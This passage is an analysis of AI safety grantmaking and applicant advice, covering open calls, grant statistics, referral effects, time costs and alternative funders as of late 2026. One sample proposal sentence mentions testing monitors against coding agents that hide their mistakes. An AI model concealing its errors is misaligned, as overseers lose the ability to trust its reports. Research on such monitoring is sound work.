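The calls did reach people well beyond the funder's usual circles. Narayanan (2025) forwarded the technical call to a computer science mailing list at Auburn University in Alabama, five weeks before the deadline. The message included the funder's invitation to people who had "barely thought about" the research topics. A year later, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) announced another of the AI calls to science faculty, which covered training programmes, events and other work that brings people into the field. Arizona State University did the same for the 2026 call on AI and global health.

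Academics commonly hear about grants through notices like these, and many of them will never read a forum for alignment researchers. But the notices show only who could have applied, and they help people at universities most. UC Santa Cruz offered its faculty help with writing proposals, and in return asked them to notify the office and fill in an internal form first. Independent researchers don't have to fill in the form, but they don't get the notice or the help either.

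The Alignment Project has much better evidence about its applicants, who came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Since each institution sent at least one application, the ten that sent the most can't have supplied much more than two-fifths of the total. The AI Security Institute published these figures in one sentence, and Coefficient Giving could presumably do the same for its own calls.

The closest thing to evidence on whether the technical call attracted newcomers is a colleague's comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel's post about his job. The colleague thought that many of the people Mendel had funded would otherwise have worked on something else. If that's right, his grants brought new people into the field. However, Mendel also approaches researchers himself, and the colleague didn't say how many had come through the call. Applicants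 also have a reason to tell a funder that its money would change what they work on.

Another commenter uses the call as a reading list for people who want to move into AI safety, to get them thinking about experiments they could run. So the call may have influenced some people who never applied.

### Grants before and after the 2025 call

The public grant listings are a poor basis for judging whether the open calls changed who was funded. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten AI grants awarded between October 2024 and February 2025, probably too early for any of them to have come from the technical call. A list that Open Philanthropy had online in mid-2025 has 25 AI grants, including six from the Good Ventures list. A general list of Open Philanthropy grants from July 2025 adds one more for technical safety.

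Judging mostly by their titles, and leaving out policy work, training courses and forecasting, five of the earlier grants and 11 of the later additions were for technical safety:

| | October 2024 to February 2025 | Later additions, by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical grants | 5 | 11 |
| Median size | $775,000 | $660,000 |
| Grants to universities | 4 | 4 |
| Universities' share of the money | 98% | 65% |
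| Universities outside the US | 2 (Oxford and Jena) | none |
| Grants to organisations funded before | at least 2 | at least 3 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion that universities, and especially foreign ones, did worse after the call, even though they point that way. The samples are tiny, and the later list has no dates. Two of its grants, both to the Centre for the Governance of AI, are labelled "February 2025" but are missing from the Good Ventures list, so some of the later technical grants may also predate the call. Three of the 11 were for less than $50,000, the call's usual minimum, and were probably unrelated to the call.

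Many of the call's awards probably came too late for these lists, since the form stayed open until 15 July and staff wanted about two months to decide on each full proposal. Redwood Research and Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, definitely got money through the call but don't appear in the later additions. Redwood received $1.1 million, according to Good Ventures, and Sun won two grants, according to a university notice copied by the grants directory Granted AI. Redwood was already one of the funder's largest technical grantees, so at least some of the call's money went to people the staff knew well.

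In the earlier period, the grants to the University of Maryland and Friedrich Schiller University Jena probably also came from an open call, the 2023 benchmark call. In October 2024 a forum post, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, counted $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, of which 68% was for benchmarks and other evaluations. Without those, technical giving had fallen significantly. A grantmaker replied under the post that much of the year's technical grantmaking had gone to evaluation projects from the benchmark call. The shift towards benchmarks is the clearest effect of an open call visible to outsiders in the grant records, but it concerns what people worked on rather than who they were.

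First-time recipients are especially hard to count because the lists name organisations, not the people who lead the research. A new professor at Berkeley would look like a repeat grantee because Berkeley has had many grants. A grant can also be listed under a person instead of their university. Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois, has a $680,000 grant under his own name, so the table doesn't count it as university money.

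Some newcomers don't appear in a count of recipients because the money reaches them through another organisation. Redwood's $1.1 million was for working with outside researchers, who aren't named in the grant record. Open Philanthropy also gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, to make grants to researchers at universities including Maryland and UC Santa Barbara. Those researchers would count as a single established grantee, FAR.AI.

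A bigger problem for a full 2025 count is that the public listings must be missing many technical safety grants, unless the funder counts grants differently. Outside tallies found between 226 and 232 public AI grants that year, while Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 for technical safety alone. If the listings were complete, at most about 30 grants would be left for governance, training and everything else. That is hard to believe, given that 13 of the 25 grants in the mid-2025 list were for such work. If the missing grants are mostly small ones to individuals, the listings leave out many of the grantees most likely to be new.

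The typical size of a grant is also uncertain. The funder's totals for 2025 give an average of less than $785,000, but it hasn't published the number of technical grants for 2024. Mendel wrote that his team had roughly tripled both its headcount and its grantmaking within a year, and thought the range of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. This suggests the team didn't turn to weaker projects in order to spend more, though it was judging its own grants.

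### From the first form to the award

A 300-word form is easy for anyone to fill in, but a stranger can be at a disadvantage at every later stage. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom staff know 80. Staff invite half of the people they know and a quarter of the strangers to write full proposals, then fund the same fractions of those:

| | Strangers | People staff know | Strangers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
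| First forms | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Full proposals | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Grants | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A person the staff know has a 25% chance of a grant, and a stranger has about 6%. The call has still helped strangers. If the funder had made 10 grants before the call, five of them to strangers, strangers' share of grants would be unchanged, but four times as many strangers would be funded. A critic who compares shares and a grantmaker who counts the strangers funded could therefore disagree about whether the call had worked, even if both had the same complete records.

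Applicants the funder doesn't know may do worse even without favouritism. The AI Security Institute assessed every Alignment Project application for "team capability" as well as for relevance, feasibility, innovation and whether people could act on the results. It makes sense to ask whether a team can do what it proposes, but a team can show this most easily if it has already done something similar.

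Some of the Alignment Project's winners were senior academics from other fields who were new to alignment. They led two of the three projects featured in the announcement. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on more predictable ways to train AI models. The third project was from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Announcements tend to feature well-known people, so the other 57 projects may differ. But a call can be open to other disciplines and still be less open to little-known applicants. According to Open Philanthropy, the 2021 alignment call also funded people at well-known universities, including MIT, Stanford and New York University.

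Other calls have funded a wider mix of groups. The AI Safety Fund is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists well-known safety groups such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, but also Morgan State University in Baltimore, which is not a major centre of AI safety research.

The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications, and its staff worked with those applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would help before expert reviewers judged the proposals. Of the 101, 60 received funding. This help was probably worth more to newcomers, because people who have dealt with a funder for years already know what a convincing explanation sounds like.

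Applicants to the governance call probably did better if they knew the funder's general outlook, and the views of individual staff matter too. In its job advertisement for the technical team, Coefficient Giving said it expected to "rely significantly on grantmakers' inside views" about grants and often about entire research agendas. An inside view is a person's own understanding of a subject, as opposed to what other experts think. Relying on inside views lets a grantmaker back an idea that a committee would reject, but an applicant's chances may then depend on which of three people reads the proposal.

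In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas he couldn't fund, sometimes because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest or lacked the money. When a proposal is hard to evaluate, a familiar applicant has an advantage, because the evaluator can partly rely on what they know about the person.

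Knowing an applicant can create a conflict of interest. One of the 42 ACX grants, $50,000 for lamps that kill germs in the air, went to a team that included Misha Gurevich, a personal friend of Alexander's who had long helped evaluate applications. Alexander disclosed this in the announcement and brought in an outside funder to help cover the grant. Readers generally can't see such relationships, or how they were handled, for Coefficient Giving's grants.

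*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a public database of AI safety projects looking for money, argues that big funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and projects already in their networks. The database is meant to help the many smaller projects outside those groups, so its builders have an interest in describing the gap as large. But a small grant from one funder can also give a newcomer something to show the next funder.

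The first round of ACX Grants, in 2021, supported a blog reader named Nathan Ashby who was starting policy work in Australia. That work grew into Good Ancestors, which Alexander describes as one of the country's most influential AI safety organisations. In December 2024, Good Ventures gave it $523,800. Nobody has said that the first grant led to the second, but by then Good Ventures could judge the organisation on several years of work.

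## Choosing a route as an applicant in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Coefficient Giving had closed its broad calls for AI governance and technical safety research, so someone who simply wanted money for a research project had no open call to answer. It was still taking applications for several kinds of related work:

| Route | Latest known status | Mainly for | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
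| Capacity-building call | Open on 16 August 2026 | Training, events, groups and media about AI risk | Usually within three months |
| Career development and transition funding | Open on 2 July 2026 | Individuals who are studying or changing careers | About six weeks |
| Programmes and events call | Open on 17 February 2026 | Courses, fellowships and conferences on global catastrophic risks and related subjects | Usually within three months |
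| Project Tailwind | Open in September 2026 | Founders of AI safety organisations | No fixed time, and perhaps no reply |
| Global health and wellbeing call | Closed on 21 August 2026 | Preparing for AI's effects on health and poorer countries | No longer relevant |

Applicants should check each programme's status again before writing an application, because Coefficient Giving can change them at any time. The status of the programmes and events call is the least certain. The University of Washington still listed it as rolling in late August, but it had posted the notice in March and may not have updated it. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have extended the August deadline that Arizona State University announced for the global health call.

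The capacity-building call is the broadest of those still open. According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, it covers almost any project that brings people into the field, supports those already there or adds to public discussion. Grants range from small sums for individuals to several years of support for organisations, and UC Santa Cruz told its faculty that the average was around $300,000. A university lab is unlikely to get general research money this way but might get funding for a summer fellowship it hosts. It is worth applying even if you aren't sure you qualify, since staff can pass an application to another team.

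A conference about AI risk could fit either the capacity-building call or the one for programmes and events. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* asks applicants to submit AI events to the capacity-building call, but says the choice is unlikely to affect the outcome.

### A current grantee

The first step toward a renewal is still to contact the investigator who handled the latest grant, as Open Philanthropy advised. The most likely mistake is to do this too late. A complex investigation can take up to six months and payment more than two, so a university abroad that wants a large renewal from Coefficient Giving should write to its investigator eight or nine months before the money runs out.

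Grantees can also ask for too little. Oehlsen wrote in September that Coefficient Giving was encouraging its strongest grantees to plan for more, including bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. Most of the grants above $20 million it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from 2026. A group that asks for last year's budget plus 5% may be asking for less than its grant investigator would like to support. But staff expect to keep turning down good proposals, so a group shouldn't hire on the assumption that a bigger request will succeed.

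If the investigator has left, or the fund behind the last grant has closed, the grantee needs a new contact and can ask one of the old contact's colleagues for an introduction. Project Tailwind is another option for an organisation that wants to start something separate. Coefficient Giving welcomes pitches for new teams inside existing organisations, which may already have the staff and reputation that a new group would lack.

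### A researcher with a known adviser

The technical call is closed, so if a machine learning doctoral student's supervisor knows one of the technical grantmakers, the supervisor should email that grantmaker a short recommendation and attach the student's plan. The student could also apply to another funder and name the supervisor as a reference.

The supervisor's name will probably get the plan read, which is a problem if the plan isn't ready, because a busy investigator may not read a second version. The supervisor should also mention any friendship or shared project with the grantmaker, so the funder can deal with a conflict of interest early.

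University overheads can also stop a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions* describes the 10% limit for universities as non-negotiable, while other organisations can typically charge 15%. On direct costs of $300,000, a university can charge at most $30,000, but one that normally charges 50% would expect $150,000. The student should therefore talk to the university's research office before anyone contacts the funder.

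### Writing a useful referral or first form

In the governance call, staff first looked at an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and plan for reducing risk. The applicant can explain the plan in the form, but a referral is often better evidence of track record and judgement.

A referral helps more when it describes work an investigator can check than when it says "She is brilliant." For example, it could say that she spent four months repeating a well-known experiment, found that the result didn't hold, and told the original researchers before publishing. That account shows both persistence and judgement. A good referral also explains how the referrer knows the person and which parts of the project the referrer can't assess.

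Open Philanthropy wanted research projects to have a realistic scope. It expected that applicants would usually have a particular audience in mind, know which nearby questions they were leaving out, and have some idea of whether their answers would be firm or tentative. It also suggested asking whether any of the most likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

The first sentence of an application should show what the applicant will do and who might act on the result. "We will study the oversight of AI agents" is too vague to do this. A better first sentence would be "We will test whether three monitoring methods catch coding agents that hide their mistakes, and if none does, companies should not let these agents approve their own code."

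An applicant who names an experienced advisor to make up for a short track record should first get the advisor to agree to a specific task, such as reviewing the experimental design, because an investigator may well ask the advisor about it.

### A newcomer without contacts

Someone with no contacts who wants to move into AI safety should probably start with career development and transition funding. It pays for things like graduate study, unpaid internships and a few months of independent study, and people in any country can apply. The short application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, any university transcripts and a few questions.

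According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, staff look for people who have thought critically about how the activity would lead to useful work, even if their plans are uncertain. They also want the money to make a difference, so they may turn down a promising person who could get equivalent support elsewhere. An applicant who already has a scholarship should explain what the scholarship prevents them from doing.

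One recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a course run by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. Her grant paid for a master's degree, and she now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another, Bryce Cai, planned to study technical safety but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, which then hired him. Cai estimates that without the grant his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to feature, so typical results may be less impressive.

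The main alternative is a structured training programme, which also introduces newcomers to people who can later vouch for them. By late 2026, many winter programmes have already closed. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list for people outside the usual academic and lab hiring routes, recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms now, since nearly every programme keeps one open between rounds.

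Project Tailwind is easy to find but a poor first choice for most newcomers. In *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, Coefficient Giving staff write that they expect many of their most promising leads to come from talent scouts, paid referrals, networking and events. The public form is for founders with a strong track record whom these efforts miss. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated. It doesn't promise to reply, so someone whose own writing was wrongly filtered out might never find out.

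### How many hours a grant takes

The funder estimates that the governance call's first form takes up to one hour, a full proposal two to six hours and an investigation about 20 hours.

Open Philanthropy did not publish pass rates, so the ones here are assumptions. If staff invite a quarter of applicants to write a full proposal, investigate half of those proposals and fund half of the projects they investigate, about 6% of applicants get a grant. That is close to the rate in *ACX Grants Results 2025*.

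Sixteen applicants each spend an hour on the first form. Four of them write full proposals at four hours each, which adds 16 hours. Two go through investigations, which adds another 40 hours, and one gets a grant. The total is 72 hours per grant, or 64 if a full proposal takes two hours and 80 if it takes six.

A referral might double the chance of an invitation. It might also replace both forms with a one-hour call, after which the investigator looks into half of the projects:

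| | No referral | Referral doubles the chance of an invitation | Referral leads to a call instead of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an investigation | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a grant | about 6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Expected hours per applicant | 4.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Expected hours per grant | 72 | 64 | 44 |

The call makes a grant four times as likely but cuts the hours per grant by only about 40%. If half of all investigations fail, each grant takes two investigations on average, and those two take 40 hours in total regardless of how the applicants reached that stage.

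A referral can waste time if it leads to investigations of weak projects. If only 30% of the investigations after a call led to a grant, the expected time per grant would rise to 73 hours, slightly more than for applicants without a referral.

For any one applicant, the average matters less than the stage at which they fail. Three-quarters of applicants without a referral lose only an hour, assuming they have already worked out a plan, so the first form is worth trying even when the odds are poor. An applicant who fails after an investigation has spent about 25 hours. An applicant can't expect to win by sending the same idea 16 times.

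### Someone who needs less than $200,000 a year

Under the governance call, people with projects this small were directed to other funders first, though they could still apply if those funders turned them down. Project Tailwind grants also start at $200,000, and usually cover 9 to 18 months of work. The capacity-building and career programmes have no such minimum. A $60,000 workshop for people entering AI safety therefore fits the capacity-building call, while someone who needs $60,000 to write a policy report should start with another funder.

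Muehlhauser's estimate in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* helps explain the preference for larger grants. He thought a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour. At that rate, the grantmaker would have to finish a $60,000 grant in four hours, including calls and paperwork.

Inflating a $60,000 project to $200,000 is likely to fail, because staff check whether the budget suits the plan, and it would make the applicant look like a poor judge of costs. An applicant who mainly needs computing may not need a cash grant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights.

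### Starting with another funder

Several other funders make grants that Coefficient Giving would consider small:

| Funder | Scale | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000 | The year's rounds closed by July |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million expected in its first round | Taking applications in mid-November |
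| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 per grant | Taking applications, with possible delays |
| Manifund | 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000 | Taking applications; some grants take only days |
| BlueDot Impact | About $4 million expected in 2026 | Fast grants for individuals and new projects |

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's organisation launched in July 2026, is probably the best place for most people to start, because many funders can see a single application. The application has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individuals, companies and charities from almost any country can apply, but sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible.

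The platform pays evaluators to assess projects and recommend how funders should divide their money. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, evaluators can recommend any organisation, even one that hasn't applied, and they also see applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. A small request to one of these can therefore reach much larger donors. In the announcement post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka named Dustin Moskovitz as one of the big funders of the first round, so some of the fortune behind Coefficient Giving may now reach projects that its staff have never considered.

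One drawback is that, by default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can read an application and may share it with outsiders, so applicants should leave out sensitive details. Another is that evaluators, like busy investigators, have some reason to prefer larger grants. They earn 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so an evaluator with $1 million to direct earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one project or 20.

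Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months. People who can't wait may get money from a "direct grantor", who has a personal budget and can make grants immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of that award refills the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $40,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar arrangement called speculation grants. Habryka wrote that an applicant generally needs one to be considered on the same basis as others in the main round, although the fund's evaluators can make exceptions. With these grants, a small amount of money from one person directly affects whether larger donors look at the project.

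Calls on narrower subjects also open occasionally, often briefly. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first form took under an hour to complete. The call closed on 23 October.

Winning a small grant elsewhere won't necessarily bring a project to Coefficient Giving's attention, since Muehlhauser didn't recognise many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees. Once there is something to show, the recipient should write to an investigator and explain what the first grant paid for, what came of it and what a larger one would allow.

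Having several funders also protects a project less than it might seem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have much of their wealth invested in AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, both donors might cut their giving at the same time. A grantee who can choose might therefore prefer two years of funding now to one year with a good chance of renewal.
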